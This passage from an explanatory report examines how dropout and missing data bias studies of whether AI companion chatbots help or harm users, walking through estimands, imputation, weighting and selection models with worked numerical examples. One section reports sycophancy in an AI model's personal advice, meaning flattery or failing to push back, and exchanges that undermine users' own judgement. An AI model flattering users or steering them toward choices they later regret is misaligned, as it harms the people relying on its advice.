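| Half gained 1 point and left, and the rest did not change | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
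| Half lost 1 point and left, and the rest did not change | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

Only in the fourth case does the loss of leavers flatter the companion. In the third it makes a helpful product look harmful.

Some evidence supports the second history, in which unhappy people seek out chatbots. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. A 12-month study described in Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) points to both the first and second histories, with lonely people turning to chatbots and perhaps becoming lonelier. Evidence for the third and fourth comes mostly from interviews with people who left and from their forum posts.

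Whether surveys of current users make companions look better than they are depends on the question. Asking people whether a companion has helped them probably does, because those who found it useless had little reason to stay. This may also partly explain the link between intensive use and higher wellbeing on Character.AI. The intensity scale includes pride in using chatbots and regret at the thought of losing them, and people with bad experiences are unlikely to report those feelings, if they are still users at all. Comparisons of how lonely or unhappy people are can be biased in either direction.

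### What company data can and cannot show

A company knows when each user opened an account and last used it, so it could count those who left far better than any outside researcher, but it rarely knows how those people are doing.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, made the fullest use of company data so far, alongside a randomised trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. For most power users, a given cue rarely or never appeared, but for a small number it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average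 across all users would hide those few people, and a sample could miss them.

The study also surveyed 4,076 people through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. The survey missed people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the site, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. People could also ignore the pop-up, so Phang and colleagues warn of selection bias. Power users were slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend, though few people in either group did.

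To see whether emotional use grew over time, the researchers fitted a trend line to each power user's conversations. Emotional cues stayed level or declined for most people and increased for a few. The analysis included only people with at least 14 separate days of use, about half of the power users, so it would miss someone who became intensely attached and quit after ten days. Part of the decline may also be an artefact, because people entered the group on an exceptionally busy day and their later days were likely to be more ordinary.

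Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% were emotional or personal, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In conversations about advice, coaching, counselling and companionship, a model rated the user's mood from −1 to +1, and the researchers compared the first three messages with the last three. The last three were rated slightly more positive. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but noted that the analysis did not track individuals and could not show lasting benefits.

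The comparison has gaps even as a measure of mood. It included only conversations with at least six messages from the user, so it excluded anyone who gave up in frustration after three. People also tend to begin with their problem and move on to practical matters, which Anthropic says in a footnote may explain the improvement. And each conversation counts once, so people who have more conversations have more influence on the result. Suppose nine people each have one upsetting conversation and never come back, while a tenth has 91 that cheer her up. Then 91% of conversations end well, even though only 10% of the people had a good experience.

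Even a perfect measure of mood at the end of a chat would not show how someone's life is going. A man can finish every evening's conversation feeling better and still, over a year, stop calling his friends. Retention rates cover a longer period but don't measure wellbeing, since people leave both when their lives improve and when the companion upsets them.

In its newer reports, Anthropic looks for specific kinds of harm. It searched 1.5 million Claude conversations, which The Decoder dates to a single week in December 2025, for exchanges that might undermine a person's own judgement, such as Claude drafting a confrontational message that the person sends unchanged and later regrets. Roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, had the potential for severe harm of this kind. Users tended to view the potentially harmful exchanges favourably, which is another reason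 not to treat satisfaction at the time as evidence of benefit. One week of data cannot show whether these users later changed their minds, or who had stopped using Claude before that week.

For another report, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan. Willison (2026) quotes a passage giving the rate of sycophancy (flattery or a failure to push back) as 9% of these conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used the results to train a later model, Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often on relationships as its predecessor. These rates are useful, and a company can act on them quickly. But they describe the advice, not what happened to the people who took it, and Anthropic considers how to measure good guidance an open question.

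Outside researchers have begun to get access to company data. In a pilot that started in February 2026, Anthropic let groups including a University of Oxford lab and the evaluator METR write questions for Claude to answer about each conversation in a sample. The sample leaves out anyone who stopped talking to Claude before the sampling period.

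## When a user quits, what should count as the companion's effect?

Even if researchers could find everyone who had quit an AI companion and measure how they were doing, they would still have to decide whether to count a person's wellbeing months after deleting the app when judging the companion. They can't settle this with statistics, because it is a choice about which question to ask. Until they make it, they can't say which data are missing.

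Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, compare two imaginary trials of the same online programme for depression. Trial A surveys people only while they use the programme, then fills the gaps with a statistical model. Because the model has data only from people still using the programme, it estimates what would have happened if nobody had stopped. Trial B surveys everyone after eight weeks, including people who stopped, so it estimates what happens when people get access to the programme and some of them stop.

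Both trials could call their analysis "intention-to-treat", which means following everyone who was randomised and analysing them in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, and excluding people who stopped would undo that. But many researchers use the label for any analysis that includes everyone in their original groups, even if a model estimated some of the outcomes, so the label doesn't show which question a trial answered.

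### The estimand and its five strategies

An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), recommends defining it before designing the trial. For a companion, it might be the average difference in wellbeing after six months between lonely adults who receive the companion and those who do not.

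The definition must also cover what the guideline calls intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and either change what a later measurement means or prevent it from existing. Examples include quitting the companion, switching to a rival app, and starting therapy. ICH describes five strategies for handling such events, and each changes the question being studied.

Suppose researchers give 100 people a companion. After six months, 60 still use it and have gained 3 points of wellbeing. The other 40 quit. They were 1 point below their starting level when they quit and are 2 points below it at six months. A control group without the companion shows an average change of 0.

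| Strategy | Question about the companion | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How do people fare after receiving it, whether or not they keep using it? | (60 × 3 − 40 × 2) / 100 | +1.0 |
| While on treatment | How do people fare up to the point where they quit? | (60 × 3 − 40 × 1) / 100 | +1.4 |
| Composite | How do people fare if quitting counts as a bad outcome, scored −5? | (60 × 3 − 40 × 5) / 100 | −0.2 |
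| Principal stratum | What does it do for people who would keep using it? | 3 − 0 | +3.0 |
| Hypothetical | How would people have fared if nobody had quit? | Needs outcomes that nobody observed | Unknown |

The treatment policy strategy matches the original idea of intention-to-treat. Researchers often complain that it is "biased towards the null", because people who quit dilute the effect. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) reply that the result is not biased, because it correctly describes the effect of being assigned the treatment.

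The while-on-treatment figure is higher because it excludes the further point that leavers lost after quitting. If they lost it through grief for the companion, the figure omits part of the harm. Heinrich and colleagues warn that this strategy can miss a suicide or hospital admission soon after someone stops. The strategy also compares people at different times. If everyone's mood sinks over the winter, a trial that scores leavers in November and controls in February will make the companion look better than it is. Hernán and colleagues don't accept the strategy as an estimand because it specifies which data to use but doesn't define the effect.

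The composite result depends on the penalty score that the researchers chose for each leaver. This companion would look helpful if that score were above −4.5 and harmful if it were below. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, advise against a composite when the event can happen in only one group, as is the case here because the controls have no companion to quit.

A principal stratum is a group defined by what people would do under each treatment, such as everyone who would keep using a companion if they received one. The +3 is correct only if the controls who would have stayed also average 0. Suppose those controls gained 1 point, while the controls who would have quit lost 1.5. The control average is still 0, but the companion's effect is now +2 on people who stay and −0.5 on people who leave. Researchers can't check which case is true because they don't know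 which controls would have stayed. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy the most challenging of the five for that reason.

In the example, the hypothetical strategy's answer depends on how the 40 leavers would have fared if they had stayed. If they would have gained 3 points, the effect is +3. If they would have fallen to −4, it is +0.2. Kahan and colleagues add that researchers must specify what would have prevented the event, which here is quitting. Giving the companion a better memory might have kept a bored user and pleased him, but having it beg users not to go might have kept a distressed user and made her worse.

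The strategy works better for events that someone could realistically have prevented. *Disrupted Companionship* records cases in which a company withdrew the companion, including the discontinuation of Yara AI. It makes sense to ask how users would have fared if the company had kept the product running, because the company could have done so. The answer would still rest on assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed.

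### When quitting is a success

E9(R1) gives the example of a patient who stops taking a drug because of toxicity. Researchers may count that patient as a treatment failure, which is reasonable for a drug that works only while people take it. But some people quit a companion because their lives have improved.

Researchers studying online therapy have already met this problem. In *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention for Adults*, 5 of the 15 people interviewed had left because they felt they had got what they needed, while 8 gave negative reasons. *Use of tailoring features and reasons for dropout* quotes one student who stopped because they soon felt very well and another who got worse and went to a psychologist. In *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, Simon, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025) classified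 103 of the 233 patients in their trial as dropouts because they had completed fewer than seven of the eight modules within 12 weeks. That definition would also include a patient who was sleeping soundly after module five and stopped.

Teenagers' posts about Character.AI are similarly mixed. Of the 318 posts in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, 40 described realising that the chatbot was harming the writer's life, 18 described using it less after new social contact, and 17 gave censorship as the reason for quitting. The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so they are not a sample of all users.

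A composite that penalises every leaver can therefore count a good outcome as a bad one. Suppose that 10 of the 40 leavers in the example quit after making friends and ended 4 points up, while the other 30 ended 4 points down. The average for all 40 is still −2. The composite gives each of the 10 a score of −5, although they did better than the people who stayed. If researchers penalise only the other 30 and use the true scores of the 10, the effect changes from −0.2 to +0.7.

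ICH allows researchers to treat the same event differently depending on why it happened, if they record the reason accurately. Reasons for quitting a companion are hard to record accurately because people drift away without deciding to, and someone who says "I got bored" may have been lonely, busy or upset.

Another approach, from Hernán and colleagues, is to include the acceptable reasons for stopping in the definition of the treatment. In their example, the treatment is to take the diabetes drug semaglutide and stop if serious side effects occur. A patient who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not followed that plan. A trial of AI companions could study the plan "use it when you want company, and stop if it upsets you or you no longer need it". A teenager who quits after finding a boyfriend has followed this plan.

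Researchers could then estimate the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone had followed the plan. They could not do this just by excluding people who broke the plan, because those people may have differed from the rest from the start. They would have to measure and adjust for whatever influenced both whether people followed the plan and their wellbeing.

The treatment policy strategy doesn't require judging whether quitting was good or bad. It counts the 10 happy leavers at +4 and the 30 unhappy ones at −4, and the effect remains +1.0.

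In the year-long Character.AI survey, 108 people who answered the second survey had quit the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and scored their use as zero. They repeated the analysis with only the 331 people who still used it, found consistent results, and called this a robustness check. Kahan and colleagues reserve robustness checks for analyses that target the same estimand as the main analysis. Removing the leavers changes the estimand because it limits the population to people who stayed, so the consistent results do not show that the main analysis handled leavers correctly.

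### Death leaves no later wellbeing to measure

A user who quits and ignores a survey still has a level of wellbeing that the researchers failed to record, but a user who has died has none. As ICH puts it, "Measurements after a subject dies do not exist." If researchers use a statistical model to fill that blank with the scores of similar users, they are estimating something that never existed. They can't use the treatment policy strategy, because it needs the later score. They can rarely use the hypothetical strategy, because they would have to explain how the person would have avoided death.

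Leaving out the people who died can also mislead, even in a randomised trial. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains that if the treatment affects survival, and some characteristic affects both survival and the outcome, the survivors in the two groups are no longer comparable. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 90 score 6 on a wellbeing scale and 10 are severely distressed and score 1. Five of the distressed people in the control group die, while everyone with a companion survives, and nobody's wellbeing changes. The surviving controls average 5.7 and the companion group 5.5, so the companion appears to lower wellbeing even though it saved five lives. If the companion had instead caused five such deaths in its own group and all the controls had survived, it would appear to raise wellbeing.

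*Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes that are truncated* describes alternatives from critical care, where many patients die before follow-up. Researchers can include death in a composite outcome or estimate the effect on people who would survive under either treatment. The second option again raises the problem of identifying a principal stratum, and it does not measure lives saved or lost.

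For companions, a composite outcome is the better choice. Researchers could compare the share of each group who are alive and no worse off than at the start. The objections to penalising leavers don't apply to counting deaths as bad outcomes, because people can die in either group and death is never a sign that the companion succeeded. Researchers must find out which non-respondents have died, and should also report deaths separately, since a few deaths would barely change the composite.

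### Which question suits which decision

Someone deciding whether to start using a companion doesn't know whether she will be among the 60 who stay or the 40 who quit, so the treatment policy effect of +1.0, reported with each group's outcomes, suits her best. The +3 for people who stay would help her only if she knew in advance that she would stay. Kahan and colleagues warn that acting on such a figure can harm people outside the stratum, here the 40 who end up 2 points down. If she plans to stop at the first sign of trouble, the per-protocol effect of that plan is closer to what she wants to know, though it is harder to estimate.

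A company testing a change to a feature is studying a different population, its existing users. It should randomly assign them to the old or new version and compare everyone assigned to each, including people who leave because of the change. If it compares only those who remain, a feature that drives unhappy users away will seem to have made people happier. The hypothetical strategy is useful here for problems the company can fix, such as a fault that locked some users out.

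A regulator judging whether a product is good for the public also needs the treatment policy effect, because people will quit outside the trial too. According to Heinrich and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency recommends estimating this effect when people stop taking a drug for depression. But an average close to zero is weak evidence of safety when most people lose interest. If 90 of 100 people quit unchanged and the other 10 stay and lose 5 points each, the treatment policy effect is only −0.5. ICH similarly warns that in trials meant to show one treatment is no worse than another, the groups may look alike simply because people stopped their treatments. So a regulator should also ask how many people suffered serious harm, both while using the companion and after quitting, and how the heaviest users fared.

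### Why researchers still need outcomes from people who quit

If the researchers in the 100-person example stop surveying people when they quit, they never record the final −2. They can still calculate +1.4, −0.2 or +3, but not the +1.0 that a prospective user or a regulator most needs.

The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) therefore recommends that trials keep collecting key outcomes from people who stop treatment, unless there is a compelling case that the cost outweighs the benefit. It says that although many people may stop a treatment, there is very little reason for a trial to lose many of their outcomes. It also recommends that consent forms explain why these outcomes matter and encourage people to provide them even if they stop treatment. For a companion trial, that means telling participants at the start that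 they can delete the app and still answer the surveys, and sending those surveys outside the app.

The National Research Council also recommends designing trials to keep as many people as possible on the treatment, but this fits companions less well. ICH cautions that preventing events that would normally occur in practice makes a trial less like ordinary life. Paying participants to keep talking to a companion would reduce the quitting that the trial needs to observe. Researchers can pay them to answer surveys instead.

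Some leavers will still not reply, and the estimand determines how to fill in their missing answers. Suppose only 20 of the 40 leavers answer the final survey, and they average −2. If the researchers assume that the other 20 resemble them, the treatment policy effect is +1.0. If their model instead assigns the missing leavers the same +3 as the people who stayed, the result is +2.0, but the analysis mistakenly treats half of the leavers as though they had never quit.

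## What can be corrected when recorded facts explain who is missing?

Analysts can use the leavers who answered to represent those who did not only if the two groups fared alike. When outcomes are missing at random, people who match on everything recorded fared alike on average, whether or not they answered. Several statistical methods rely on this assumption and differ in what the analyst has to model. Because they all depend on the recorded facts, a study that never recorded the relevant ones gains little from any of them.

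### Two shortcuts that fail

Many researchers analyse only the people who answered, a method called complete-case analysis. Others carry the last value forward, replacing a person's missing final score with their most recent score.

Blankers, Koeter and Schippers (2010), in *Missing Data Approaches in eHealth Research*, tested complete-case analysis and carrying the last value forward on data from a Dutch online self-help programme for problem drinkers. The 124 people with complete records averaged 2.62 drinks on a particular day three months after joining. The researchers deleted half of those answers, mostly from people who scored high on another recorded variable, and tried to recover the average. Complete-case analysis gave 1.39 drinks, making the programme look far more successful than it was, because the deletions had mostly removed heavier drinkers. Carrying the last value forward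 gave 4.85, making the programme look far less successful than it was, because it replaced the missing answers with the amounts those people drank when they joined.

When people would have changed anyway, carrying missing people's earlier scores forward can make a chatbot with no effect look harmful or helpful, depending on which group loses more members. Researchers sometimes defend the method as cautious because it assumes that missing people did not improve. Suppose everyone's wellbeing rises by 4 points over the spring, with or without a chatbot, and that 27% of a chatbot group and 9% of a waiting list disappear after the first survey, the dropout rates in the trial by Tong and colleagues. Carrying their first scores forward gives average gains of 2.92 points in the chatbot group and 3.64 on the waiting list, so the chatbot seems to do 0.72 points of harm. If everyone's wellbeing had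 fallen by 4 points instead, the chatbot would seem to help by the same amount.

In 2006, the US drug regulator, the FDA, described the method as problematic in a draft of its *Guidance for industry* on outcomes that patients report themselves. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main checklist for reporting randomised trials, says the assumption behind the method will rarely be valid.

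*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* explains that a complete-case regression, which uses only the people who answered, is unbiased if the chance of answering is unrelated to the outcome once the regression includes the right facts about people. For example, if only age and initial loneliness influence who answers, a trial can safely compare companion users with controls of the same age and initial loneliness. If only the final outcome is missing, filling it in from those same facts adds no information. More elaborate methods are useful when the study also has other data on the missing people, such as a halfway survey or a log of their use.

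### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times, with different plausible values. In a study of companions it would go as follows.

1. Using the people who answered, the analyst fits a model that predicts final wellbeing from the recorded facts, such as age, initial loneliness and hours of use.
2. For each person who did not answer, a computer draws a value at random from the range that the model predicts for someone like them. Two people with identical records will usually get different values, as two real people would.
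3. The computer repeats the draws, each time varying the model itself within its margin of error, to produce several completed datasets.
4. The analyst runs the planned analysis on each dataset as though nothing were missing.
5. The analyst combines the results by a set of formulas known as Rubin's rules.

The combined estimate is the average of the separate ones. Its variance, the square of its standard error, is W + (1 + 1/M) × B, where W is the average squared standard error of the separate estimates, B is the variance between those estimates, and M is the number of datasets. Suppose five datasets give effects of +0.3, 0, +0.2, +0.5 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.2. The combined effect is +0.2. W is 0.04 and B is 0.045, so the variance is 0.094 and the standard error is about 0.31. An analyst who filled the gaps only once would report a standard error of 0.2, because she would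 be treating her guesses as participants' actual answers.

The model in step 1 should include everything in the planned analysis, plus facts that predict either the missing values or who is missing. A close substitute for the missing outcome is especially useful. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* gives the example of researchers who lacked some participants' IQ scores at 15 and used their national exam results at 16.

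Multiple imputation doesn't always give an accurate estimate. On the drinking data, where the true average was 2.62, Blankers and colleagues got 2.88 from one imputation program, 3.06 from another and 1.49 from a third. The third estimate was barely better than the one they got by ignoring the missing people. Drinking data are hard to model because many people report no drinks and a few report a lot. Hours spent with an AI companion probably follow a similar pattern.

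### Likelihood methods

Likelihood methods find the model that makes the recorded answers most probable, without filling in the missing ones. They use every answer each person gave, so someone who stopped after the first survey still contributes one answer.

The usual version for repeated surveys is a mixed model, in which each person has their own typical level of wellbeing. A low score in the first month therefore helps predict that person's score in the third. If many people with low early scores later drop out, the model lowers its estimate of the final average to account for them. Full-information maximum likelihood applies the same principle to models of several linked variables, such as loneliness, use and dependence. "Full information" means that the analysis uses every recorded answer, including those from people with incomplete records.

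*Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* (White, Kalaitzaki and Thompson, 2011) compares several methods for handling missing outcomes in a trial of Down Your Drink, an interactive website for people who wanted to drink less. The trial randomised 3,746 people to that site or to one that only gave information. After three months, 38% of the interactive group and 46% of the controls reported how much they were drinking. None of the analyses showed that the interactive site helped. Among those who answered, the interactive group drank 4% more than the controls, after adjusting for differences between the groups at the start. The difference was 6% with a mixed model and 5% with multiple imputation. When the researchers added logins and pages viewed to the imputation, it rose to 9%, with a confidence interval from 2.6% less drinking to 22.5% more.

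White and colleagues expected the mixed model and the imputation to agree because both use much the same information under the same assumption, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that the assumption is true. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* treats agreement between a complete-case analysis and multiple imputation as reassuring. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of method, but all these estimates would be wrong if heavy drinkers avoided the survey for reasons that no record captured.

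### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting leaves the missing people out of the calculation and counts some of the others more than once. Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952 for surveys that deliberately sample some people more heavily than others. Someone with a one-in-four chance of being in the data represents four people, so their answer gets a weight of 4. In general,

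estimated average = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ),

where the sums run over the people who answered, yᵢ is person i's outcome, and pᵢ is the probability that someone with the same recorded facts would answer.

Suppose 100 lonely people and 100 people who are not lonely start using an AI companion. A year later, 25 of the lonely people and 80 of the others answer a survey.

| Group at the start | Entered | Answered | Average change among those who answered | Weight | People represented |
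|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 100 | 25 | −4 | 4 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 100 | 80 | +2 | 1.25 | 100 |

The plain average of the 105 answers is (25 × −4 + 80 × 2) / 105 = +0.57, so users seem to have gained slightly. With the weights, the average is (100 × −4 + 100 × 2) / 200 = −1.0. The plain average is positive only because lonely people made up half of those who started but less than a quarter of those who answered.

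The corrected figure of −1.0 is right if the 75 lonely people who didn't answer also averaged −4. If they averaged −6, perhaps because the worst affected could not face a survey, the true figure for all 200 people is −1.75. If they averaged 0, perhaps because many had made friends and lost interest in the study, the true figure is +0.5, which is much closer to the uncorrected +0.57 than to the corrected −1.0. Weighting corrects for having too few lonely people in the data, but it can't show whether the lonely people who answered had similar results to those who didn't.

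In a designed survey, researchers choose each person's probability of being selected, so they know it exactly. With dropout, they have to estimate each person's probability of answering, usually with a regression, and small errors matter most where that probability is low. If only one of the 100 lonely people had answered, that person would get a weight of 100 and determine half the result. If none had answered, no weight could represent the group. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) found in simulations that weighted estimates became biased and much less precise when the model of who answers was only moderately wrong.

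Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate less variable but reintroduces some of the bias. *Trajectories of late‐life job insecurity and labor force participation* (2026), using a long-running survey of older Americans, limited its weights to the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Of its eligible participants, 22.5% were lost to follow-up and 12.0% died, and the weights made the remaining participants represent both groups. That is reasonable for people who are alive but stopped responding, but a companion study should not weight its remaining users to represent those who died, because the dead have no later wellbeing to estimate.

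Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with prediction. The analyst predicts everyone's outcome from the recorded facts, then corrects the predictions by the weighted average of their errors among the people who answered. Suppose that, in the example, a poor model predicts a change of 0 for every lonely person and correctly predicts +2 for everyone else. The average prediction is +1. The 25 lonely people who answered averaged 4 points below their prediction, and with a weight of 4 they lower the total by 400, or 2 points per person. The result is −1.0 again. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero, so wrong weights would have done no harm. The estimate is therefore sound in large samples if either the prediction model or the weighting model is correct. When Kang and Schafer tried doubly robust methods with both models somewhat wrong, none did better than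 plain prediction, and they concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one". The method also does not remove the bias if outcomes are missing not at random.

### When use and wellbeing affect each other

Loneliness at the start is fixed, but over a year a person's wellbeing and their use of a companion can affect each other. Heavy use in January might leave a woman lonelier by June. That loneliness might then lead her to use the companion more, or to delete it, and might also affect whether she answers the December survey.

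Studies of dangerous work have the same problem, which epidemiologists call the healthy worker survivor effect. Workers whose health is failing tend to cut their hours or leave, so the people exposed to a hazard the longest are those healthy enough to stay, and the hazard looks safer than it is. *Unstable hours, unequal health* (2026), a study of American workers, describes this effect as a feedback loop in which work affects health and health affects later work. The study followed people even after they left their jobs, and counted having to limit work for health reasons as a bad outcome rather than as dropout.

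Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects*, studied 93,918 South Koreans who worked with medical radiation. Using an ordinary regression that adjusted for whether people were still employed, they estimated that exposed men died at 1.26 times the rate of unexposed men, with a confidence interval that included no difference. With G-estimation, a method designed for this kind of feedback, the estimate rose to 2.55. Among women it fell from 2.12 to 0.72, though both figures were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The choice of method clearly changed the estimates a great deal, but G-estimation has its own assumptions, so 2.55 is not necessarily correct.

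In the companion example, neither leaving June's loneliness out of the analysis nor adjusting for it works. Leaving it out fails because it affects both later use and final wellbeing. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why adjusting for it also fails. First, if heavy use in January made people lonelier by June, comparing people who were equally lonely in June hides that part of the harm. Second, the comparison creates a new bias. Among people who were equally lonely in June, those who had hardly used the companion probably had some other reason to be lonely, such as a bereavement. If the bereavement also lowers their wellbeing in December, light use will look worse than it is.

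Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, show the size of the problem with an invented group of 15,000 people, for whom they set the correct answer in advance. Their variables are abstract, but the exposure could stand for companion use in each half of a year, the risk factor for loneliness at midyear, and the outcome for depression at the end of the year.

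| Method | Depressed if everyone always used it | Depressed if nobody ever used it | Apparent effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups directly | 51% | 39% | +12 points |
| Adjust for loneliness at midyear | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| Weight by the chance of each pattern of use | 48% | 66% | −18 points |

The last row is the true effect. A helpful companion looks harmful in the direct comparison and useless after ordinary adjustment.

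The direct comparison fails because people who became lonely tended to start using the companion. Of the 10,500 people who didn't use it in the first half of the year, 6,300 became lonely, and 90% of those then started using it. Most of the 3,990 people who never used it had therefore not become lonely, and few were depressed.

Weighting makes up for the lonely people missing from the never-users. A person had a 70% chance of not using the companion at first and, if lonely by midyear, a 10% chance of still not using it. The combined probability is 0.07, so each of the 630 lonely never-users gets a weight of about 14.3, and together they represent 9,000 people. The 3,360 never-users who were not lonely had a probability of 0.56 and represent 6,000. Depression affected 90% of the lonely group and 30% of the other group, so the weighted rate is 66%, or 9,900 of 15,000 people. The weighted group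 is 60% lonely, the same share as among everyone who started the year without the companion, so the calculation keeps whatever effect early use had on loneliness.

A marginal structural model is an equation for the average outcome if everyone had followed a given pattern of use. Here it is

percentage depressed = 66 − 14a₁ − 4a₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 for use in the first and second half of the year and 0 for no use. Analysts estimate it with a weighted regression. With two periods there are only four patterns of use, and an analyst could estimate each separately, but twelve months of use or non-use allow 4,096, so some simplifying equation is necessary. It can be wrong even when the weights are right. If Shinozaki and Suzuki assume that use has the same effect in both periods, they get a reduction of 9 points for each, which misses that early use mattered far more.

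Adjusting for dropout from the study requires a second weight. *Effect Estimate of Time-varying Social Support and Trust*, a study of Japanese mothers, multiplied each woman's weight for the support she had received by a weight for her chance of staying in the study. In a study of AI companions, the first weight would adjust for who keeps using the product and the second for who keeps answering. If a woman's pattern of use had a probability of 0.5 and her chance of answering was 0.25, her weight would be 1/0.5 × 1/0.25 = 8. If a man deleted the app but kept answering, his months without the companion would count as part of his pattern of use.

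Multiplying weights makes extreme ones more likely, and the method fails if some patterns of exposure are impossible. Lee and colleagues avoided weighting because nobody receives radiation at work after leaving the job. People who delete an AI companion can usually come back to it, so weighting is more feasible for companion studies, unless the company has withdrawn the product.

The method also needs repeated records. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a 2026 review of research on medical radiation workers, found that only 3 of 16 studies tried to address the effect, and all three treated changing circumstances as fixed at the start. A study of AI companions that measures use and loneliness only once would have the same weakness.

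### Which records would help, and what they cost

Baseline questionnaires are probably not enough to correct for dropout. No personal characteristic reliably predicted dropout in the chatbot trials that Jabir and colleagues reviewed. If age and initial symptoms hardly predict who answers, weights based on them will all be similar and will correct very little. Researchers also need the same facts about people who drop out as about those who stay, and they often don't have them, according to *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*. Studies of AI companions therefore need to collect these facts before users drop out.

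The easiest record to collect is how people used the companion in the weeks before they left: days active, time spent, and whether use stopped suddenly or faded. This record helps correct the bias only if it predicts wellbeing as well as who responds, and on its own it can't show whether someone left better or worse off.

Short, regular mood reports would help show which users are getting worse. In the example of 100 lonely users, suppose a one-question check after a month had shown that 40 were getting worse and 60 were steady. At the end of the year, 5 of the first group answer and average −8, while 20 of the second answer and average −3. Those 25 people still average −4, but each now has a weight of 8 in the first group or 3 in the second. The weighted average for all 100 lonely users is therefore −5, and the estimate for all 200 users moves from −1.0 to −1.5. Weighting by the one-month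 answers corrects for some of the difference between lonely users who answered at the end of the year and those who didn't.

Recording people's reasons for leaving could explain more of the missing data. The FDA encouraged companies to find out why each patient withdrew, at the time of withdrawal, and to use the answer in the analysis. *Development of guidelines to reduce, handle and report missing data* (2022), written for trials in palliative care, includes collecting these reasons among its top five recommendations. A study of AI companions could ask people why they are leaving when they delete the app and again when they withdraw from the surveys, since the reasons may differ. The absence of people who ignore both questions would remain unexplained.

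Collecting any of these records reduces users' privacy. A usage log shows when someone is awake and alone, and together with mood reports it could amount to a diary of a depressive episode. People's stated reasons for leaving may reveal a break-up or self-harm. Researchers would learn most about a person's state of mind from conversations, but these are also the most intrusive record and often contain other people's secrets.

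Collecting intrusive records can also make the missing-data problem worse. Jabir and colleagues list privacy concerns among the factors linked to dropout from digital health trials. If a study demands full transcripts, the people with the most to hide may refuse or leave, and their outcomes would then be missing for a reason these methods can't handle. A company could instead give researchers weekly usage totals without the conversations, while the researchers collect mood reports themselves, outside the app. Participants should be able to refuse to share usage data and still answer the surveys, so that their outcomes can still be recorded.

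## What can be concluded when dropout depends on outcomes nobody saw?

If someone drops out because a companion has made her miserable, and nothing in her records shows it, the methods in the last section will misjudge how she fared. Molenberghs and colleagues proved that the data alone can't correct this mistake, so analysts have to choose what to assume. Some assume a particular link between people's outcomes and whether they respond. Others try a range of assumptions to see which would overturn the result, or assume almost nothing and report every result that the data allow.

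### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman studied women's wages, which researchers can observe only for women who have jobs. If women stay at home when employers offer them low wages, the average wage of working women overstates what women in general could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression and showed how to estimate that variable.

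His model has two equations. In a study of AI companions they would be

wellbeing: yᵢ = xᵢβ + εᵢ

response: person i answers if wᵢγ + uᵢ > 0.

Here xᵢ stands for the recorded facts that affect a person's wellbeing, wᵢ for the recorded facts that affect whether they answer, and β and γ for the sizes of those effects. Everything unrecorded goes into εᵢ and uᵢ. The model assumes that these two follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the outcomes are missing at random. If it is positive, people who did better than their records predict were also more likely to answer, so the respondents look too healthy. Their average is

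E(yᵢ | answered) = xᵢβ + ρσλᵢ, where λᵢ = φ(wᵢγ) / Φ(wᵢγ).

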